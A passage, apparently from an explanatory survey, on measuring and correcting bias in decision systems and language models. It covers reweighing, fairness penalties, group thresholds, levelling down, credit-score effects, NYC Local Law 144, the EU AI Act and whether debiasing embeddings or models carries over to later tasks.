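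Refusals need separate treatment, because counting them as zero bias would reward models for not answering. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to choose between candidates based on their names, which is arguably the right response, so the ranking excludes it. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate next to the bias score. A buyer needs both, since even a fair model is of little use for screening applicants if it declines every hiring question.

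More items would make a ranking steadier. If an instrument has reliability r and someone wants to raise it to R, the number of items has to grow by a factor of

R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)).

To reach a reliability of 0.8 on models as similar as these, Marked Personas would need about 248 items instead of 40, BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32, and Hiring about 38 instead of 12. These figures are rough because the reliabilities are uncertain.

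The formula assumes that the items measure the right thing. With 38 items, the hiring test might rank models fairly consistently by how they choose between two equal candidates when forced to pick one. An employer whose software scores each applicant separately, or passes a shortlist to a manager, would still have to test that software with realistic applications and the instructions it will use at work.

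## Changing decision systems: when equal numbers leave the harm in place

When an employer or bank finds a gap between groups in a system's decisions, engineers can try to close it by changing the training data (pre-processing), the training procedure (in-processing) or the rule that turns scores into decisions (post-processing). Each approach can make the chosen numbers more equal. Whether it helps the people who were worse off depends on what the records measure, how the gap closes and what happens to people after the decision.

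### Reweighing the training data

A learning algorithm normally counts every past case once. Reweighing, a pre-processing method that Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described in 2012, counts some cases more than others, so that group and label are unrelated in the weighted data. Each case gets the weight

(number of such cases expected if group and label were unrelated) / (actual number of such cases).

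In the earlier hiring example, 50 of the 100 job applicants in group A and 20 of the 100 in group B are qualified. Overall, 35% are qualified, so if qualification were unrelated to group, each group would have 35 qualified and 65 unqualified applicants.

| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 50 | 35 | 0.70 |
| A, unqualified | 50 | 65 | 1.30 |
| B, qualified | 20 | 35 | 1.75 |
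| B, unqualified | 80 | 65 | 0.81 |

During training, a mistake about a qualified member of B now counts 2.5 times as much as a mistake about a qualified member of A, so the finished model tends to score members of B higher than it otherwise would.

Reweighing equalises the base rates in the training data. It does not guarantee equal selection rates, because the groups may still differ in other ways that affect the model's predictions. Using it also assumes that the model should not learn the gap in the records, because the gap comes from prejudice or from circumstances the employer wants to disregard. Reweighing leaves every label unchanged, so if a prejudiced manager marked a capable member of B as unqualified, the model still learns from that person as an example of an unqualified applicant.

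### Adding a penalty to training

Training usually means adjusting a model's formula until some measure of error is as small as possible. An in-processing method can add a penalty for unfairness to that measure:

total = error rate + λ × |selection rate of A − selection rate of B|.

The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much error to accept in exchange for a smaller gap. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, analyse a version for banks in which the penalty reduces profit. When λ is zero, the bank maximises its profit, and as λ grows, its policy approaches exact parity. Developers who prefer equal opportunity can use the gap in true positive rates instead.

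The penalty reduces whichever gap is in the formula, but the formula does not specify how. The original applicant program makes 28 mistakes in 200 decisions, an error rate of 14%, and its selection rates differ by 30 percentage points. It could close the gap by hiring 30 more people from B, only 5% of whom are qualified according to their scores. Each of these hires would add 0.9 mistakes on average. It could instead reject 30 of the people it had selected from A, 80% of whom are qualified, which would add 0.6 mistakes each. Rejecting people from A adds fewer mistakes, so the penalty leads the program to do that once λ exceeds 0.3. This closes the gap and raises the error rate to 23%, but group B gains no jobs.

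### Setting a threshold for each group

Post-processing leaves the model alone and changes how its scores are used. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to do this for the two criteria they proposed, equal opportunity and equalised odds. For equal opportunity, the procedure is:

1. Use past records to calculate each group's true positive rate at every possible threshold.
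2. Pick a target rate, such as 80%, and find the threshold that produces it in each group.
3. Add up the cost of the resulting mistakes, repeat this for other targets, and keep the cheapest.

Equalised odds is harder to achieve because the false positive rates have to match too, and there may be no pair of thresholds that equalises both rates. The lender can solve this by randomising some decisions. Suppose a strict threshold gives a group a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%, while a lenient one gives 90% and 40%. Tossing a fair coin for everyone whose score lies between the two thresholds gives 75% and 25%. By weighting the coin, the lender can reach any point on the line between the two results.

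Hardt and his co-authors tried their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a hypothetical lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. They compared the lender's profit under each rule with its profit when it chose the most profitable threshold for each racial group.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
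| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, Black people who would not default had a much harder time getting a loan than white or Asian people who would not default. Equal opportunity removes that difference at a cost of about 7% of the profit. Hardt and colleagues see the cost as an advantage because inaccurate assessments now reduce the lender's profit, which gives it a reason to collect better information. Under a single threshold, a lender has little reason to learn how to assess a small group accurately, and creditworthy members of that group are denied loans as a result.

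The method requires the lender to know each applicant's group and to treat groups differently, which Liu and colleagues note may face legal challenges. It also assumes that the records show who deserved a loan. Even the demonstration used a stand-in, counting people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account. At the usual cut-off score for the best loans, 18% of people met that definition, although only about 2% of individual new loans went unpaid.

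Hardt and colleagues advise users to choose reliable outcomes, and they do not regard passing their test as proof of fairness. To show why passing is not proof, they describe two imaginary lenders. One adjusts its scores according to race. The other uses only income, which directly affects repayment and also differs by race. The scores, outcomes and races have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no test based only on those three variables can distinguish racial profiling from the use of income.

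### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so they use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of artificial intelligence in clinical reasoning, cites an industry estimate that such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one of these tools using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

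The software predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that, because access to care is unequal, White people are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick members of racial minorities, and so run up higher bills. The software could therefore rate a Black patient with badly controlled diabetes as healthy if the patient seldom saw a doctor.

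Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They did not observe this change at a hospital that had removed the disparity.

A check for demographic parity would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected, so the software selected them about one and a half times as often as White patients. Someone who saw only those rates might have concluded that the software favoured Black patients, and equalising the rates would have taken places away from them. The rates should have differed by much more, because Black patients were so much sicker.

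Equal opportunity would not have helped either if the auditor had used the software's own label, because it would have required only that the software find the same share of high-cost patients in each group. Patients who were very ill but had received little care would have counted as true negatives. The researchers found the disparity by comparing the health of patients with the same score, which required information about illness that the cost label left out. The remedy is to replace cost with a label closer to need.

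Supporters of parity measures can reply that demographic parity is most useful when labels are bad, because it ignores them. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) recommends it where past data are likely to reflect prejudice and people do not agree on a true answer, as in hiring. The warning sign in the earlier résumé tool, which was trained on assessors' ratings, was that it picked far fewer women than men. That gap is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show what the right rates would be. For the health software, equal rates would have been wrong.

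### Making one group worse off

The penalised applicant program closed its gap by rejecting people from group A. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down, which means making a better-off group worse off without making anyone else better off. Their main example is software that predicts who will develop lung cancer. Suppose it identifies 90% of the future cases among white patients but only 70% among Black patients. If developers have it flag more Black patients whose risk is uncertain, it will find more cancers but also lead to more unnecessary scans. Say this raises the figure for Black patients to 80%, and going further would cause an unacceptable number of false alarms. The developers can still close the remaining ten-point gap by having the software stop flagging some white patients. The software then satisfies equal opportunity, but it misses ten more of every 100 white patients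 who will develop cancer than it did before, without making any Black patient safer.

This happens so easily because parity constrains only the difference between two rates, not their level. A program satisfies demographic parity whether it selects everyone or nobody. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the criterion. Changing decisions on the cases the model is least sure about reduces accuracy least, so the most accurate way to reach parity is often to switch some uncertain cases to acceptances in one group and to rejections in the other.

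Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, including IBM's version of reweighing. In each case the gap shrank partly because the better-off group's results got worse. They also cite a 2022 study in which Dominik Zietlow and colleagues found that most fairness methods for image recognition narrowed the gap in true positive rates while lowering the average rate for every group. This wouldn't be visible in many published results, because researchers often report only the gap. If two groups start with rates of 90% and 70%, the gap falls from 20 points to zero whether both end at 90% or both end at 60%.

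Courts and governments have levelled down too. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black and white residents then had equal access because neither group could use the pools. The closure also insulted Black residents by showing that the city would rather have no pools than desegregated ones.

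Levelling down is sometimes defensible when it serves a wider goal or when groups share a limited budget. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while a court decided whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian residents supported this as a temporary step towards equal rights. A college that has spent lavishly on men's sports may be unable to spend as much on women's, so it may have to cut the men's budget to treat both fairly. But missing a white patient's cancer serves no wider goal and frees no resources that a Black patient needs.

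Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. Developers might require the cancer software to find at least 80% of future cases in each group. A developer who also cares about accuracy would then have no reason to lower the rate for white patients from 90% to 80%.

They tested the idea on the Adult dataset, a standard set of American census records that researchers use to test income prediction. The model predicted a high income for women far less often than for men. An ordinary parity constraint raised the women's rate and lowered the men's. A minimum rate raised the women's rate to match the men's and left the men's unchanged. For the same remaining gap, accuracy was lower than under the parity constraint, because the model had to change decisions about women in which it was more confident. The test shows that developers can avoid levelling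 down, but it can't show that anyone benefits, since nobody receives anything when a model predicts that they have a high income.

Meeting a minimum rate also requires spare capacity. If the employer in the applicant example had to select at least 50% of each group, it would have to hire 100 people instead of 70. If it has only 70 jobs, every extra place for group B must come from group A. This is redistribution, because group B gains what group A loses, and whether it is fair depends on the reasons for it. In medicine the limit may be scanners and staff, so Mittelstadt and colleagues want hospitals to pay for the extra follow-up that a more cautious system requires.

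### Loans that lower credit scores

So far, being selected has been good for the person selected. A loan can do harm, because a borrower who defaults ends up with a worse credit record than before. Liu and colleagues built a model of what happens to a group's average credit score after a bank adopts a fairness rule. In their main simulation, a borrower's score rises by 75 points if they repay and falls by 150 if they default. Someone whose chance of repaying is r can therefore expect a change of

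75r − 150(1 − r),

which is positive only if r is more than two-thirds. The bank is more cautious than that. If it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it makes money only on people with r above 80%. People between 67% and 80% would benefit from a loan on average, but the bank turns them down. A fairness rule can help by getting them loans. It does harm if it goes on to people below 67%.

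A small example shows how this can happen. Imagine a minority group in which every 100 people divide as follows.

| Chance of repaying | Number of people | Expected change in score from a loan |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +52.5 |
| 75% | 20 | +18.75 |
| 50% | 60 | −37.5 |

Left to itself, the bank lends to the top 20, and the average score over all 100 people rises by 10.5 points. Lending to the top 40 would raise the average by 14.25 points, the largest possible gain, but lending to 80 would lower it by 0.75 points.

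Whether demographic parity helps or harms the minority can depend on the relative sizes of the groups. Suppose now that 80% of the majority group have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance, so the bank lends to 80% of the group. Under demographic parity, the bank must lend to both groups at the same rate, and it chooses the most profitable one. If the minority is 18% of the population, turning away good majority customers would cost the bank more than making bad loans to a few minority customers. It therefore lends to 80% of each group, and the minority's average score falls. If the groups are the same size, bad loans to the minority cost too much, so the bank lends to 40% of each group. The minority's average score then rises by 14.25 points, but half of the majority's borrowers lose their loans.

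Liu and colleagues found the harmful pattern in a simulation with the same credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used. When a default cost the bank four times as much as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers as a group, while equal opportunity and profit-seeking without a fairness rule did not. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three lowered it. Liu and colleagues also proved that neither fairness rule is always better. Equal opportunity can lead a bank to lend to fewer members of the disadvantaged group than it would without a fairness rule.

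These results depend on the model's definition of harm. In the main version, a loan refusal doesn't change a person's score, so a family that can't buy a house or a business that never opens appears only as a missed gain. The model covers one round of lending and uses group averages. The score changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and with a smaller penalty for default, more of the extra loans would help.

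Liu and colleagues also point out that parity rules do better when a bank underestimates a disadvantaged group's chance of repaying. Suppose the 60 people the bank gives a 50% chance of repaying would actually repay 80% of the time. Lending to 80% of the minority would then raise its average score by about 26 points instead of lowering it. As with biased hiring records, the case for parity is stronger when there is evidence that the scores are unfair to the group.

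If a bank can predict how its loans affect borrowers, Liu and colleagues suggest that it choose the lending rate that most raises the disadvantaged group's scores while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. In the example, the bank would lend to the 75% borrowers but not the 50% ones. The effect of a loan is hard to know, however. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a method that needs no formula for the effect and instead learns from records of what happened to people after an existing system's decisions. A lender would have to keep such records, for instance of borrowers' later savings, and few fairness tests require them.

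### New York City's impact ratio

A law can also focus attention on one number. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. Employers must get an independent bias audit of these tools every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use the tools, or face civil penalties (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

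The audit centres on the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often.

In the applicant example, group B's ratio is 20% / 50% = 0.4. Auditors calculate ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations such as Hispanic women. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign under the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool.

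The ratio is demographic parity written as a fraction, so it has the same gaps. It doesn't account for who was qualified, so a tool that picked people at random would score close to a perfect 1. The employer in the applicant example could also reach 1 by rejecting 30 more people from group A. The required categories don't include age or disability, and the figures leave out people who never applied because an advertisement put them off.

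For tools that give scores instead of selecting people, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This measure can miss the disparity that matters most to candidates. Suppose half of each group scores above the median, but the ten highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio for women is 1, but if the employer interviews only the top ten, no woman gets an interview. Checking the employer's shortlists would reveal the disparity.

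In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported in *Null Compliance* that student investigators had checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs are exempt, because the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders cannot distinguish these employers from those ignoring the law.

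The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, also had trouble telling them apart. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's first two years of enforcement. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the agency handled complaints. According to the comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency struggled most when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants have the same difficulty, because someone who does not know that software rejected them has no reason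 to complain.

### Disparate impact and the EU's AI Act

American federal law gives unequal selection rates a bigger role than Local Law 144 does. Since *Griggs*, the case about high-school diplomas, a worker has been able to challenge a hiring practice for its effects without proving that the employer meant to discriminate. Congress wrote this disparate impact rule into employment law in 1991. Even if the employer shows that the practice is necessary for the job, the worker can answer that an equally good alternative would produce a smaller disparity.

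In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). An executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, so workers can still bring these cases themselves. But they now have less help from the government, and an individual applicant rarely has the data to show how a tool treats thousands of others. Some states have instead added protections. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, regardless of intent.

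The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment and credit scoring, to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's fundamental rights. They must also take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce those biases. Developers often need sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to compare groups, and the Act lets them use it for this purpose under strict conditions. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must also limit the risk that its biased outputs become its future training data.

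These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems such as recruitment software.

The Act does not prescribe a formula like the impact ratio, so developers can choose a measure that suits the harm, such as how ill patients are at a given risk score. They can also choose one on which their product already does well. Because the duty concentrates on data, a developer might also respond by balancing the number of men and women in the training set, which would not correct a label that records cost instead of illness.

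## Changing a model's internal associations: does it make decisions fairer?

Unlike engineers who set a lender's thresholds, developers of a language model often don't know which decisions it will affect, because other companies will build products with it. Many researchers have therefore tried to weaken a model's stereotyped associations before anyone uses it. They expect a résumé filter or hate-speech detector built on the corrected model to treat people more fairly.

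In 2022 Steed and colleagues named the "bias transfer hypothesis", the idea that stereotypes a model learns in its initial training reappear as harmful behaviour when someone adapts the model to a task. If the hypothesis is right, one correction by the developer could protect people in every product built on the model. Otherwise, an employer could buy a "debiased" model and still reject the same applicants.

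### Measuring an association

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues is the classic measure of intrinsic bias. It uses four lists of words. X and Y are the words under test, such as scientific and artistic terms, and A and B are the words to compare them with, such as male and female terms. For each word w in X or Y, a program calculates

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over all a in A − average of cos(w, b) over all b in B.

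The cosine, cos, is 1 when two words point in the same direction in the embedding and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive s means that w is closer to the male words. The effect size is then

(average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y).

Suppose list X contains "programmer" and "engineer", with scores of 0.06 and 0.04, and list Y contains "nurse" and "librarian", with scores of −0.04 and −0.06. The averages differ by 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.051, so the effect size is 1.96, close to the maximum of 2. The program then checks whether chance could explain the result by dividing the same words into two equal lists in every possible way and counting how often the difference is at least as large. With four words, this happens in one of the six possible divisions, so real tests need longer lists.

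Dividing by the standard deviation makes the effect size measure how cleanly the two lists separate, not how strong the associations are. If an engineer cut every association score in the example by 90%, the effect size would still be 1.96. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

Some of the associations contain accurate information as well as stereotypes, so removing them removes both. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that female names were closer than male names to words about family, with an effect size of 1.81. They also found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly an occupation's word was associated with women in the embedding and the share of women among American workers in that occupation.

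Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe a simple program in which such associations would certainly affect the output. It rates a film review by adding up how close each word is to positive and negative words. Since European American names are closer to the positive words, a review that mentions them gets a higher score than the same review with African American names. Most real products instead pass the embedding to another model, which learns from its own examples which features to use, so the association may have no effect on the output or may be amplified. People's associations don't always predict their behavior either. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which scores on the psychological test that WEAT imitates did not predict how cooperatively people behaved.

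### Removing a gender direction

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known method for removing associations, using a word embedding trained on Google News articles. In an embedding, analogies can be solved by subtracting one word's vector from another's. The step from "woman" to "man" is about the same as the step from "queen" to "king", but in this embedding it was also about the same as the step from "homemaker" to "computer programmer".

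Their main worry was that a search engine could rank men above women. If the embedding places "John" closer to computing terms than "Mary", a search for a computer science student could put John's page above an otherwise identical page about Mary.

The method has three steps:

1. Find the gender direction. Take ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", subtract one word's position from the other's, and find the single direction, g, that best accounts for the ten differences.
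2. Neutralise the words that should have no gender, such as "nurse". Each word w becomes w − (w·g)g, where w·g is the word's position along the gender direction. The program then stretches the result back to a length of 1.
3. Equalise pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Both words get the same position in every respect except gender, and the program places them at equal distances on either side of the neutral point. "Babysit" was closer to "grandmother" before this step and is equally close to both afterwards.

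The method needs a list of words that keep their gender, and it neutralises all the others. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 218 words for this list from dictionary definitions, then used a classifier to extend it to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases.

To test the result, they had the embedding produce 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each one. Before the change, 19% of the analogies struck most of the workers as stereotyped, compared with 6% after it. The embedding had completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse" and now completed it with "physician". It still matched ovarian cancer with prostate cancer, as it should, and its scores on standard tests of quality hardly changed.

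Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that people could use the new embeddings in applications "without amplifying gender bias", but their evidence was about analogies and embedding quality. They did not build the search engine and check whether Mary's page moved up.

### What the removal leaves behind

Neutralising a word deletes one number out of 300 and leaves the others almost as they were. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.50 and each has a gender component of 0.2, which is well above the average of 0.08 that Bolukbasi and colleagues found for 327 occupations. After neutralising, the cosine is

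(0.50 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.2²) = 0.48.

The two words are still close to each other, so a program can treat them alike even though neither is now closer to "she" than to "he".

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) measured how much of the original gender pattern remains after debiasing. It examined Bolukbasi and colleagues' method and the gender-neutral embeddings of Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, which push most gender information into one coordinate that users can drop. In the first test, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition, and used a program to sort them into two groups without labels. In the second, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words labelled by their original lean and used it to predict the lean of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate in either test.

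| | Bolukbasi's method, before → after | Zhao's method, ordinary embedding → gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Words sorted into the right group | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Lean of unseen words guessed correctly | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
| Correlation between a profession's original lean and its number of male-leaning neighbours | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.82 → 0.79 |

WEAT also still found significant associations between female names and words for family and the arts in both embeddings.

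Gonen and Goldberg argue that these remaining associations matter more than the analogies. Discrimination is more likely to come from a résumé classifier that learns from past hiring decisions to prefer certain words and extends the preference to words near them in the embedding space, which it can do without access to "he" or "she".

Their experiments show that a résumé classifier could still use gender, but they did not train one to see whether it would. They also chose the most strongly gendered words, where traces of gender are easiest to find. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed part of the problem. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to gender. Their method moved "receptionist" down the list of words closer to "softball" than to "football", but they had no way to measure such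 indirect links across the whole vocabulary.

### Early tests of transfer

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) compared WEAT scores, which measure associations in word embeddings, with gaps in equal opportunity and predictive parity in systems built on those embeddings. Across several tasks and languages, the two were positively correlated only in very restricted settings. Often there was no correlation, or a negative one, meaning that embeddings with less measured bias produced less fair systems. The paper advised developers to test the applications instead of relying on WEAT to judge models.

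Part of the mismatch came from the choice of words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with WEAT lists drawn from the application tests, so that both stages covered the same bias. The correlation was then moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but still low or absent for detecting hate speech. Even in the pronoun task, a system whose embedding had a WEAT score of zero showed a performance gap of about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, so someone relying on WEAT would have judged that system fair.

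*Choose Your Lenses* also found that the correlation between internal and application measures depends on the dataset. An internal measure correlated strongly with several application measures when researchers calculated both on the same dataset. When they calculated the internal measure on a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in the application measure. A high correlation may therefore reflect the shared test sentences as much as the model.

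Cao and colleagues reported in 2022 that bias did not transfer in the language models they studied, and they too blamed mismatched measures and noisy data. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues write in *Bias after Prompting* (2025) that Cao's team had compared a model's preferences between ready-made sentences with a classifier's ratings of text the model wrote. When two tests this different disagree, it is hard to tell whether the bias failed to transfer or the tests measured different things.

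Steed and colleagues changed the model and observed the effects. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, ran similar experiments on the same two tasks and got mostly similar results. They fine-tuned BERT, which means they trained it further on labelled examples of each task. In one task, the model predicted people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. In the other, it classified comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or not.

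For each occupation, Baksi and colleagues divided the share of women's biographies that the model classified correctly by the share of men's. They then added random noise to the model's embeddings before fine-tuning, and this ratio hardly changed. They also fitted the equation

log(women's rate / men's rate) = β₀ + β₁ × (stereotype in BERT) + β₂ × (share of women among the biographies).

The coefficient β₂ was larger than β₁, so the model's treatment of women surgeons depended more on how many women surgeons were in the fine-tuning data than on BERT's earlier associations.

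Baksi and colleagues removed biographies to balance the numbers of men and women in each occupation, but the gaps stayed the same because the remaining biographies still described men and women in different words. Deleting the 75 words most closely tied to "he" and "she" reduced the gap for every occupation. Those words resemble the gender associations that Gonen and Goldberg found left over after debiasing, but this experiment showed that they affected a classifier's output.

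The results on comments support the transfer hypothesis more than the paper's title suggests. When Baksi and colleagues removed comments mentioning groups such as gay people from the fine-tuning data, bias fell only in a version of BERT that had not been pretrained. The pretrained version still classified the single word "gay" as toxic, presumably because the web text it was trained on used the word as an insult. Adding random noise is also a weak test of debiasing, since it does not target any stereotype.

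### A correction that carries over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) reached a more hopeful result with a different kind of correction in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on one labelled task while correcting its bias on that task. Then they removed the final layer, which produces the answers, and fine-tuned the rest on a second task with no correction.

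They used two corrections. One penalises the model when its answer depends heavily on certain words, such as "Muslim" in a hate-speech task. The other trains a second program to guess a sensitive attribute, such as the writer's dialect, from the model's internal numbers, and trains the model to prevent it from guessing correctly.

Jin and colleagues corrected a model's bias using posts from the social network Gab, then fine-tuned it to detect hate on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They tested for bias on 25,000 harmless newspaper sentences that mention a social group. The model wrongly flagged about 27% of them without the Gab correction, 19% with it, and 16% when the bias was corrected directly on the Stormfront data. Results varied considerably between training runs, and another measure, based on a smaller number of Stormfront posts, showed no improvement.

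On other tasks the benefit was smaller or absent. After a correction for dialect, the share of tweets in African-American English that were wrongly flagged fell from 21% to 19%. For pronouns, a model fine-tuned only on the pronoun task had a stereotype gap of 8.0 points. Two-stage training without the correction widened the gap to 10.5 points, and adding the correction reversed only part of that increase, leaving a gap of 9.3. An attempt to correct three biases at once produced unusable models in five out of six runs.

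Jin and colleagues corrected the model's behaviour on a labelled task that resembled the later one, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues corrected positions in an embedding without targeting a particular task. Success with the first approach is therefore limited evidence for the second, although both happen "upstream" of the final product.

### One measure before and after prompting

Most people who use a language model today never fine-tune it, which would change its internal numbers. They only give it written instructions, called a prompt. Sivakumar and colleagues, most of them at Apple, asked whether a model's earlier bias survives prompting. They also addressed the complaint about mismatched measures by using the same measure and the same sentences at both stages.

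They tested four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families on the 3,160 sentences of WinoBias, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations. For each of 40 occupations they calculated

(how often the model picks it when the pronoun is male) − (how often it picks it when the pronoun is female).

If a model chose "nurse" for 30% of male pronouns and 70% of female ones, the score for nurses would be −40 points. The "before" score came from the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations of a sentence. The "after" score came from its answers to multiple-choice questions, with or without a few worked examples in the prompt.

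In every model, the scores before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94. Occupations that leaned male before prompting still leaned male afterward, and those that leaned furthest still leaned furthest. In a question-answering task, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. Sivakumar and colleagues note that they measured correlation and make no claim about cause.

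A correlation describes the pattern of bias across occupations but doesn't measure its size. If prompting cut every occupation's score in half, the correlation would be 1. Something close to this happened when Llama 3 8B was given a hundred examples that contradicted stereotypes, with the most biased occupations appearing most often. The average gap fell from 27.8 points with no examples to 15.1, but the correlation was still 0.91.

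Both stages also asked the model to link a pronoun to an occupation in the same sentences, so a high correlation is roughly what one would expect from giving the same test twice in different formats. The result does refute the view that prompting wipes out a model's earlier bias, but it gives less reason to think that a pronoun test can predict how a model will rank job applicants. Lum and colleagues compared tests that differed more, short tests and realistic writing tasks, and found little agreement between them.

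Sivakumar and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by changing the prompt. These are some of their results for Llama 3 8B:

| Change to the prompt | Average gap (points) | Correlation with earlier bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Add an instruction against bias | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| Have the model explain possible stereotypes first | 29.0 | 0.97 |
| Ask with neutral placeholders, then with the original words | 5.7 | 0.69 |
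| State that most people in each job are of the less expected sex | 9.3 | −0.47 |
| State that all of them are | 18.1 | −0.62 |

The neutral placeholders left the correlation at 0.88 or higher in the other three models. The false statements about jobs reversed the pattern in most models, though not in Falcon. A negative correlation means the model is still biased, but in the opposite direction. Telling Llama that all workers were of the unexpected sex also reduced its accuracy from 98% to 80% on clear sentences that matched a stereotype.

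Companies that reach a model only through its maker's website or programming interface usually can't inspect its embeddings or retrain it, as Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) point out in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*. One alternative to WEAT is to ask the model to pair words such as "home" and "career" with names such as Julia and Ben. Abramski and colleagues cite a study by Bai and colleagues in which this kind of test predicted biased behaviour better than measures of the model's internal numbers did.

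### Balancing the answers before a decision

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested the hypothesis more directly. They reduced a model's stereotypes about money and gender and then checked its predictions about credit, employment and income. Their method, Fairness-Aware Concept Unlearning (FACU), starts from questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Training changes the model to make the following total as small as possible:

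total = −λ₁ L(unlearn) + λ₂ L(learn) + λ₃ L(gap) + λ₄ L(norm).

Each λ is a positive weight that sets how much its term counts.

- L(unlearn) is −log of the probability of the stereotypical answer, averaged over the questions. Because of the minus sign in front of λ₁, training makes this term larger, which pushes the stereotypical answer's probability down.
- L(learn) is the same quantity for the opposite answer. Training makes it smaller, which pushes that answer's probability up.
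- L(gap) is the squared difference between the two probabilities. It is zero when they are equal.
- L(norm) grows as the model's answers to neutral questions move away from those of the original model. It protects the model's general ability with language.

The gap term is new. Without it, training can go past the balance point. An earlier unlearning method that lacked the term made Gemma-2 give the anti-stereotypical answer with a probability of 100%, which biased the model in the opposite direction.

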